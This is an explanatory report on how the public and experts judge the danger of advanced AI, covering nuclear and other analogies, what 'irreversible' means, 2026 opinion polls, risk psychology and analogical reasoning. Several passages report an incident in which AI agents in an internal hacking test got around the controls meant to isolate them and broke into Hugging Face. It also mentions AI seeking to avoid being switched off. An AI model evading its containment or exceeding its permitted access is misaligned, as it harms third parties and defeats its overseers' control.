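# How the public judges the danger of advanced AI: historical comparisons and whether a technology can be taken back

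## The comparisons people make and what "irreversible" can mean

Non-specialists often judge the danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with earlier technologies, especially nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the printing press. Many also believe that nobody can take a technology back once it is out in the world. People who think of AI as a kind of bomb will look for treaties and inspectors, which may seem pointless to those who think that nothing can be undone.

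Advanced AI means today's most capable AI systems, called frontier systems, and any more capable ones, including hypothetical systems that would outperform people at most mental work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls today's frontier systems general-purpose AI, meaning that a single system can write text, produce images and do many other tasks, and companies adapt it to particular jobs. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. A trained AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so much of the argument about taking AI back depends on who has a copy.

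People worry about two dangers from AI, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do with AI's help, such as fraud, cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's direction, and the *International AI Safety Report* reserves the phrase for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The report judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for this. People who follow the subject closely disagree about which danger is larger. In the column *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) puts misuse well ahead, arguing that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. Some safety researchers do not share this hope. Bilal Chughtai, whose resignation from Google DeepMind is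 the subject of the Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, thinks that researchers still understand very little about how to train systems that reliably want what humans want.

### How the comparisons became common

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022, and it had a million users within days and 100 million within months. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes how officials then looked for a way to forecast its effects. They wanted an earlier technology that had combined great promise with the possibility of mass destruction, and nuclear weapons were the obvious candidate. The comparison also offered institutions to copy. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory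 Commission.

On May 30, 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. All three dangers are what psychologists call dread risks, which people feel to be catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary, whatever their measured probability.

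Taken literally, the statement is about priorities and does not imply that AI works like a bomb or a virus, or that the same remedies would work. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to "open up discussion". In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, went much further and argued from history. He asked for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before the first atomic bomb, and said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort over AI.

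People also compare AI to things other than nuclear weapons. Iskander Rehman's *Making sense of the AI revolution*, in Engelsberg Ideas, lists several, including the steam pump, the combustion engine and Gutenberg's printing press, which spread both learning and propaganda across Europe. Klyman and Piliero point to research on lethal pathogens, where scientists must assess the risks before they begin, and mention a group at Cambridge that has suggested 55 analogies. Rehman also observes that nuclear technology has no equivalent of the alignment problem, which is making sure that a superintelligent system's values and actions stay compatible with the aims of the people it is meant to serve. Because a warhead has no aims of its own, the comparison with a weapon fits misuse of AI much better than loss of control.

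In 2026 the subject reached a mass audience. Between July 11 and 13, during an internal test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21 and published a technical report on August 26 that called the breach a "warning shot", according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Researchers had resigned with such warnings before, but *Anthropic researcher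 resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that this time two senior people still at Anthropic agreed in public, and that one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, citing the July breach and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. More departures from Google became public before the end of the month, though not all were part of the same wave. Robert O'Callahan shared the worry but said the timing of his exit was a coincidence, according to the Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*.

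### The parts of a comparison

People quickly returned to the old comparisons. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter about Amodei's essay, Alberto compares the frightened companies and unfrightened governments to Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the atomic bomb, and Truman, the president who ordered its use.

This is an analogy, an inference that what held for a known case will hold for a new one because the two share a structure. The known case, called the source, is the clash between Oppenheimer and Truman, and the new case, called the target, is the dispute of September 2026. In both, the people who built a powerful technology have come to fear it, while those with political power have not. Truman prevailed, so Alberto expects that the slowdown will not happen. The inference depends on the shared structure, so if the companies of 2026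 have some hold over governments that the physicists lacked, the outcome in the 1940s is a poor guide.

A precedent is a past event that someone cites to show what can happen or what should be done. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and he points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff. He only has to claim that banks have kept operating with supervisors on site, not that AI companies resemble banks in any other respect. A single case can show that something is possible, but it is very weak evidence of how likely it is.

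To judge how likely an outcome is, people use a reference class, the group of past cases they think the new one belongs to. Someone wondering how long a new kitchen will take, for example, can ask the neighbours how long theirs took and use the typical time as a forecast. With AI, the hard part is choosing the class. Amodei describes AI, if people handle it carefully, as the latest in a long line of technological miracles. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Rehman quotes, finds AI closer to the combustion engine or electricity than to a weapon, which places it among general-purpose technologies, those used across most of the economy. Someone who groups AI with weapons of mass destruction starts from different past cases and will probably reach a darker forecast before considering any facts about AI itself.

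Some comparisons are to events that have never happened, so we can't use them to estimate how often such events turn out well or badly. Rehman, for example, suggests that the nearest parallel to superintelligence is the discovery of intelligent extraterrestrials. He would not regard the missing record as a defect, because he thinks historical comparisons are good for uncovering new questions but bad at supplying answers. That is a fair defence of analogy as an aid to thinking, but it doesn't justify using an analogy to settle how dangerous AI is.

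### Recall, containment, restraint and uninvention

"You cannot put the genie back in the bottle" is the usual way of saying that a technology is here for good. A person who says it may be denying any of four things:

- Recall: withdrawing a product or system already released.
- Containment: limiting who can obtain or use a technology that exists.
- Restraint: choosing not to develop or deploy a technology that people could build.
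- Uninvention: the loss of the knowledge and skill needed to make the technology at all.

A withdrawn medicine shows how far apart these are. Suppose a company sells a painkiller, doctors find that it damages the heart, and the company pulls it from the market. Recall succeeds, because pharmacies send back their stock and patients soon can't fill a prescription. Containment is only partial, because some packets stay in bathroom cabinets and a laboratory abroad may keep making the tablets for buyers online. Restraint depends on others, such as rival firms developing a similar compound, who may drop it or carry on. Uninvention does not happen, because the patent describes the molecule, chemists remember how to make it, and a factory could start again next year. Someone who said the genie was out of the bottle for good would be right about the knowledge, but pharmacies would still have stopped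 selling the drug, which is what most patients care about.

Whether an AI model can be recalled depends on where its weights are. A hosted model runs only on its owner's or a partner's computers, and customers reach it over a network. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the developer of a hosted model can still do after release, including monitoring its use, cutting off access, updating its safeguards and discontinuing it. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things to downloaded copies. So the claim that "you cannot recall an AI" is true of only some systems, and equally capable systems can differ in this respect.

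Containing a technology is also different from restraining its use. Klyman and Piliero think that governments could limit who trains the most advanced models, because only a few countries make powerful enough chips, but that stopping a finished model from spreading would be nearly impossible. They still think something can be done. They observe that although the United States and China could not keep each other from acquiring the means of cyberattack, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged in 2015 not to use those means to steal intellectual property. The example shows only that rivals will sometimes promise restraint, not that they will keep the promise.

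Amodei's essay also asks for restraint, but he wants companies to build more slowly, not to stop. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". These are different objections: the first is that people could not bring about a pause, and the second is that they should not want one. Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. These reasons mostly concern whether a pause would be wise, rather than whether anyone could arrange one. Talk of genies also blurs the difference between whether a pause is possible and whether it is desirable.

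An inevitability belief is the belief that a technology will arrive whatever anyone decides, which is stronger than any doubt about a particular pause. Accounts from inside the companies can sound like this belief without expressing it. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, the other Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, no company will stop alone, but all of them might still stop together. O'Callahan reasoned similarly about himself. He thought that his own departure would have a very small effect because millions of people are pushing AI forward, but he distinguished this from having no effect.

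None of these proposals requires uninventing the technology. Even if a company deleted every copy of a model's weights, its engineers would still know how to train another.

### Irreversible release and irreversible harm

"Irreversible" is also ambiguous because it can describe either a release or a harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) applies the word to release, because once people have downloaded the weights, they can copy, alter, run and pass on the model where its developer can neither see nor influence them. This is true from the first download, but it doesn't by itself imply any damage. Other documents extend the word from release to harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks themselves as spreading "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released". This is defensible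 as shorthand, but a reader may easily take it to mean that the damage is settled on the day of release. The same passage asks for tools to trace harmful models in circulation, which would make little sense if the damage were already settled.

A release can be irreversible and still add little danger. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical know-how needed for biological work. The *Taxonomy* paper reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that other leading open-weight models, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well. The release clearly can't be undone, but how much danger it added is much less clear, because a person with bad intentions could already have downloaded a comparable model.

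Harm can also come from a model that nobody has released. An internal research model carried out most of the July breach of Hugging Face, in which agents ran code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had every power over the model that a developer can have, including the power to shut it down, but a developer can use that power to prevent harm only if it notices the problem in time. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on July 19, six days after the attack ended. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and that the economic cost was minimal. Because OpenAI regained control, the episode also falls short of loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it.

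The size of a harm is also separate from whether it can be reversed. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but societies have rebuilt after losses on that scale. Extinction is fully irreversible, since nobody would be left to repair anything. Loss of control is close to irreversible by definition, because the *International AI Safety Report* defines the term to include the lack of a way back. The definition of misuse has no such condition, and its harms vary. People may be able to repair the damage from a fraud or a cyberattack, but catching the makers of a biological weapon, even the next day, does not bring back the people it killed.

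People usually have some time to act between a permanent release and any harm. The *International AI Safety Report* says that safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents, and it lists stronger critical infrastructure and institutions able to respond to new threats among the measures that help a society absorb such shocks and recover from them. Permanence also has benefits that its critics tend to overlook. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* counts private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a small number of providers among the benefits of open weights. A hospital or university that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer later decides, because the developer cannot recall it.

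## What the public believes about AI danger and how it pictures it

Most Americans worry about AI, and most want companies to develop it more slowly. Pollsters have found that anywhere from a third to almost three quarters think AI might end humanity, depending on the question.

Six teams of pollsters surveyed Americans between September 13 and October 13, 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put AI in the headlines. The first poll, by the news organisation Politico and the London firm Public First, found that most people think AI could destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, from the political left, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), from the right, both led with that finding. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey, emphasises that people want to slow AI down without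 stopping it. Two other polls also covered the pace of AI: the Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and the poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The highest figure for fear about human survival comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The lowest comes from the poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

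| Poll | Dates in 2026 | US adults | What people were asked | Answers | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% (together 63%) | Blaze Media |
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 | Should AI development pause to reduce the risks, or continue? | Pause 48%, continue 31% | Common Dreams |
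| CBS/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 | What should happen to AI development? | Slow down; very few want a complete stop | CBS News |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to September 20 | 1,277 | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | Good 55%, bad 13% | The Straits Times |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% | Ortutay and Sanders |
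| Quinnipiac | Released September 30 | 1,202 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35% (together 73%) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 9–13 | 2,545 | How high is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | High 33% | The Pulse of NH |

Sampling error can't explain a gap of 40 points. ABC's margin of error is 2 points for its whole sample and 2.8 for questions put to only half of it, and AP-NORC's is 2.9. Quinnipiac's sample is the smallest, at 1,202 according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, but a sample of that size still has a margin of error of only a few points.

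### How the wording moves the figure

Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, while ABC asked how high they thought the risk was. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty may well be concerned about it but would probably not call the risk high. Quinnipiac's question was also easier to agree with, because it asked only whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival.

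The headline figure also depends on which answers are added together. Politico's 63 percent includes the 26 percent who saw a moderate risk, and only 17 percent thought destruction almost certain. The polls mostly agree if we count only the stronger answers. In Quinnipiac's poll 38 percent were very concerned, in Politico's 37 percent saw a significant risk or near certainty, and in ABC's 33 percent saw a high risk. So roughly a third of Americans seem to take the danger of extinction very seriously, and about another third have a milder worry or think the danger smaller. This reading is rough because nobody has put all three questions to the same people. Respondents also differ in what they mean by "moderate". Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, might tick "moderate" or "significant", depending on how he read the words.

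Small additions to a question can matter as much as the scale. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that such systems would cause significant harm to humanity if companies built them without proper safeguards. Someone who expects good safeguards could agree and still feel fairly calm about the future. YouGov asked about "a technology" rather than AI, and 41 percent were very or somewhat concerned that one would cause the end of the human race. That is lower than Quinnipiac's 73 percent, even though "a technology" covers nuclear weapons as well as AI. But YouGov asked whether a technology *will* end the human race, not whether it could threaten it, and without the word "AI" many people may not have thought of AI at all. The two polls also ran at different times, so the wording may not explain the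 whole gap.

Answers to questions about the pace of AI depend just as much on the choices offered. AP-NORC asked only for a judgement of speed, and 64 percent chose "too fast". Reuters/Ipsos asked about slowing down as a course of action, and about a third of people were unsure or gave no answer. Politico attached a reason to each of its two options. TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports them as pausing development to reduce the risks because AI is already good enough, and continuing it because advanced AI could bring important benefits. Neither option fits someone who wants a pause but finds today's AI badly lacking. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 percent chose a slowdown, while 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS found very few people in favour of stopping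 AI completely. The word "until" probably explains much of the difference from Quinnipiac's 30 percent, because a temporary stop is a milder proposal.

A headline number therefore means little without the question and answers behind it, and it can show whether opinion has changed only if the same pollster asked the same question before. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports that 61 percent believed in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation. Politico's figure three years later was 63 percent, but the question was different, so the two results do not show that opinion stayed the same. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a 2023 poll in which 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The lower figure of 55 percent in 2026 does not establish that support fell, because the earlier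 poll covered voters rather than all adults and asked them to choose between slowing down and speeding up.

Pollsters who repeated a question have found that worry about AI grew over the years but changed surprisingly little in the autumn of 2026. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in June 2025. Since 2020, Research!America (2026) has asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about risks such as job loss and data abuse. The share choosing the risks has risen from about 33 to 49 percent. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March 2026, up 11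 points from the previous April. When Quinnipiac asked again in September, after the July breach and Coxon's warning, 53 percent expected more harm. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 to 39 percent in a month, which is within the margin of error. None of these questions is about extinction, and beliefs about that may have moved further.

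### Outside the United States

Politico and Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55 and 65 percent in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while between 22 and 33 percent saw a very low risk or none. On average, 12 percent thought this outcome almost certain, compared with 17 percent in the United States.

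Support for a pause was also similar across countries, ranging from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, with the United States, Canada, France and Spain in between. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* opens by calling this a majority for suspending AI development, but only the British figure passes half. It is safer to say that more people favoured a pause than favoured continuing. In Britain and Canada, 53 percent would also accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety. By contrast, almost half of Donald Trump's voters said the United States should not let other countries get ahead, even if staying in front means taking risks.

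Americans' views on AI differ by party, though less than one might expect. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In Politico's poll, 58 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters wanted a pause, and Trump's voters favored one by 44 percent to 40. CBS News concluded that views did not closely follow age or party, and that people who expect AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

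### Which dangers people have in mind

Most people are more afraid of people misusing AI than of AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS found that majorities worried about both, but more people worried about misuse. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. A smaller share, 33 percent, saw a high risk of extinction, which also ranked below rising inequality.

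These answers came from lists that pollsters wrote, but in June 2025 Pew asked more than 5,000 adults to rate AI's risks for society and explain the rating in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) gives the reasons of the 57 percent who rated the risks high. The most common, from 27 percent of that group, was that AI erodes human skills and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18 percent mentioned false information, and 17 percent, or about one in ten of all adults, doubted that people could control AI. One man in this last group wrote that society would be too slow to regulate and that the technology would "outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes", a concern that has little to do with machines trying to kill people.

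The gap between what people will agree to and what they bring up themselves also appears in voters' priorities. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, takes this as a sign that almost nobody is very concerned. But with only two choices, a voter who can't pay the rent may name prices and wages and still mean what she says about extinction, particularly if she is thinking of a distant century. Some respondents may also have answered "likely" without having thought much about it. The poll doesn't show which of these explains more of the answers.

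People still pick nuclear war more often than any other threat when asked what could end humanity. In August 2025 YouGov let 1,128 adults choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55 percent chose nuclear war (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Climate change followed at 34 percent and a pandemic at 26 percent. Someone who likens AI to nuclear weapons is therefore comparing it to a danger that most people already consider likely to kill everybody.

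### A new kind of danger, or the next machine

Gallup's *AI* reports that Americans surveyed in June 2025 were evenly split on whether AI is like earlier technologies. Forty-nine percent called it "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", which people will learn to use for their own and society's good. Another 49 percent called it "very different from the technological advancements that came before" and a threat to humans and society.

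Each answer combines a claim about how new AI is with a claim about whether it will do harm. No answer fits someone who thinks AI is unlike anything before it and wonderful, or someone who sees it as one more harmful invention, like leaded petrol and asbestos. People can see AI as the next in a long line of technologies and still expect a lot from it. In the same survey, 56 percent thought AI would change society more than the internet did, and 52 percent more than the telephone, so at least a few people must hold both views.

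Answers differed little by sex or age, but far more by experience with AI. Among people who use generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or music) every day, 71 percent called AI the latest in a long line, compared with 35 percent of those who never use it. Gallup suggests that acceptance may grow as use expands. Digi24 quotes a similar prediction about the six-country poll from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank. He called the results a classic technology panic, with few harms today and much fear of the future, and noted that in every country except Spain at least a third of people rarely or never used AI.

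The link in Gallup's figures between using AI and being comfortable with it could run in either direction. Using AI may make people comfortable with it, but people who find it threatening also have a good reason to avoid it, and 64 percent of Gallup's respondents said they would resist it for as long as possible. Something else might also cause both, such as a general trust in technology or a job in which AI saves time. Age and sex are unlikely to explain the link, since they made so little difference to the answers.

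Gallup's other comparisons fit the idea that people's attitudes decide what they use, though they don't prove it. If the idea is right, the gap between users and non-users should be widest where people have the most choice. The gap was 36 points for generative AI chatbots, which people have to decide to use, 27 for virtual assistants such as Alexa, and about 20 for recommendations in apps, which appear whether or not anyone asks for them.

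Contrary to what Gallup suggested, opinion of AI has since worsened as more people have used it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of adults who have used a major AI tool rose from 50 percent in November 2024 to 72 percent, and that 27 percent now use one every day. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 67 percent had used AI at least a few times in the past month, but that the public's outlook for the next ten years was negative. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 36 to 47 percent, and Gallup had found that this age group was the most likely to use generative AI regularly.

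This counts against the idea that familiarity brings comfort, but doesn't refute it. Using AI might calm each person a little while news about jobs and rogue agents alarms everyone much more. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they start using AI, or give access to some people at random and compare them with the rest.

### Dread and the unknown

Psychologists have long tried to explain why some dangers frighten people far more than their death tolls would suggest. In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues developed the psychometric account of risk. They gave people a list of hazards, including nuclear power, handguns, X-rays and bicycles, and asked them to rate each one on seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people face the danger by choice, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, whether scientists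 understand it, whether it is new, and whether people can think about it calmly or dread it.

The researchers then averaged the ratings for each hazard and looked for scales that rose and fell together. A hazard that people rated as uncontrollable, for example, usually also got high ratings for catastrophe. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping ratings with a few underlying ones, reduced most of the scales to two:

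- Dread: how far people see a danger as catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable, involuntary and unfair in whom it hurts.
- Unknown: how far they see it as new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show its effects.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic mapped 81 hazards by how much people dreaded them and how unknown they seemed. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both. Nuclear war scored very high on dread but much lower on the unknown, because people know what a bomb does. DNA technology scored near the top on the unknown. Dread mattered more for policy, and the higher a hazard's dread score, the more people wanted strict regulation to reduce its risk.

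Laypeople and experts can disagree sharply for this reason. In one early study, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely tracked estimates of yearly deaths. But it is also reasonable to care whether a danger could kill a million people at once and whether those people had any say, which a yearly average leaves out. So the laypeople were not simply wrong, and Slovic did not think they were.

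AI seems likely to score high on both of Slovic's axes. It is new, even its makers do not fully understand it, and about 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But this is an inference, because the polls did not use Slovic's scales. AI is also harder to place than a reactor because people use the word for so many things. A reasonable person could give a spam filter the lowest score on dread and a superintelligence the highest.

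More recent studies therefore tend to cover particular uses of AI. For *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2025), Brauner and colleagues had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rate 71 scenarios, in fields from health care to warfare, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. In judging overall value, the public gave risk about half the weight of benefit, and the experts about a third. These ratings are evidence that ordinary people do not judge AI by fear alone, though they do not give AI a position on Slovic's map.

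Because Slovic's psychometric map shows averages, it explains a good deal about why people fear reactors more than bicycles, but much less about why one person fears reactors more than her neighbour does. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that the ratings explain only about a fifth of such differences between individuals. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since someone who has already decided that AI is dangerous may call it uncontrollable for that reason.

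### Tools, thieves and Terminators

For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked a nationally representative American sample to describe AI with a metaphor in their own words, and collected more than 12,000 answers over 12 months. The researchers grouped similar answers with statistical clustering, read and coded them by hand, and identified 20 dominant metaphors. Some people pictured AI as a tool, which does nothing until somebody picks it up, and others as a thief, which acts on its own and takes what belongs to them.

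The researchers also used language models to score how human, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. On the whole, Americans pictured AI as warm and competent. Over the year, the scores for human-likeness rose by 34 percent and those for warmth by 41 percent. These answers predate the more negative polls of 2026 and come from a period when other measures were also improving. In Gallup's surveys, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose again.

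People's metaphors for AI were correlated with their trust in it. The metaphors and the scores accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in trust and 18 percent of the variation in willingness to use AI. That is a lot for a single open question, though most of the variation remains unexplained. It is also unclear whether the metaphor or the trust comes first. For example, a translator who has lost clients to AI may call it a thief because she already distrusts it.

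Many people get a picture of AI danger from fiction before they have any experience of their own. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, brought up *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". In the 1984 film, a military computer network called Skynet turns on its makers and starts a nuclear war, so viewers see the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons in the same story. Such stories probably affect people's judgment through what psychologists call the availability heuristic, in which people judge an event to be more probable when they can easily bring an example to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described the heuristic in 1973, included both real and imagined examples. Human extinction has never happened, so people can only draw on imagined examples of it.

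Theusch used the film to explain why people in general are afraid, but that doesn't mean his own fears came from it. He said his main concern was losing his job, which he could also describe in detail, as a train of self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. Survey evidence on these stories is also mixed. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented 1,078 people in Britain with eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Concern outweighed excitement for six of them, including two of the hopeful ones. The exceptions were AI that makes life easier and AI that extends life.

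Critics of films like *The Terminator* say they teach people to look for the wrong thing. Skynet hates its enemies and builds metal soldiers, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no bodies and, as far as anyone knows, no hatred. Someone expecting armed robots could easily miss a program that copies files it should not have. But a film can also make it easy to grasp that people might build something they can't switch off. Safety researchers worry about this too, for reasons that don't depend on robots.

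### Two camps among experts

Experts disagree about AI along a similar line. Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asking which AI safety ideas they knew and how they responded to arguments for and against taking the risks seriously. Their answers divided them into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The groups differed over how important safety research is, but 78 percent of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

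The expert camps do not correspond exactly to the two halves of Gallup's sample. An expert can regard AI as the latest in a long line of tools and still fear what criminals and armies could do with it, or think AI is entirely new but still controllable. The experts disagreed about whether AI will stay under the control of the people who run it, and Gallup did not ask about that. Quinnipiac's question about human misuse and autonomous agents came closer, but a person may fear misuse more simply because it is already happening.

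Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the concern. Only 21 percent of the sample of 111 had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as avoiding being switched off. Field took this to mean that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts. That may be good advice, but the sample is small and, as in Gallup's comparison of users and non-users, the attitude may have come first. Experts who already fear AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than those who think the whole subject is science fiction.

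## How an analogy turns a past technology into a judgement about AI

People who judge AI by an earlier technology usually go through three or four steps without noticing. They recall a past case, match its parts to parts of the AI case, and apply to AI a conclusion that was true of the past case. They may then check whether the conclusion fits what people know about AI, or they may skip this step. A mistake at any step can make the judgement wrong. Psychologists and political scientists have studied all four steps, mostly using topics unrelated to AI.

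### Recalling a past case

People are bad at recalling a useful case from another field. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before trying the problem, some participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up any large force, so he splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive at the same time.

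According to the textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, about 10 percent of people solved the tumour problem unaided, and 30 percent solved it after reading the story. With a hint to use the story, 75 to 92 percent did. So most people had the answer in their memory but did not think to use it. Some of the 30 percent would have solved the problem anyway, which suggests that only about one person in five made the connection without the hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint made people significantly better at solving the problem.

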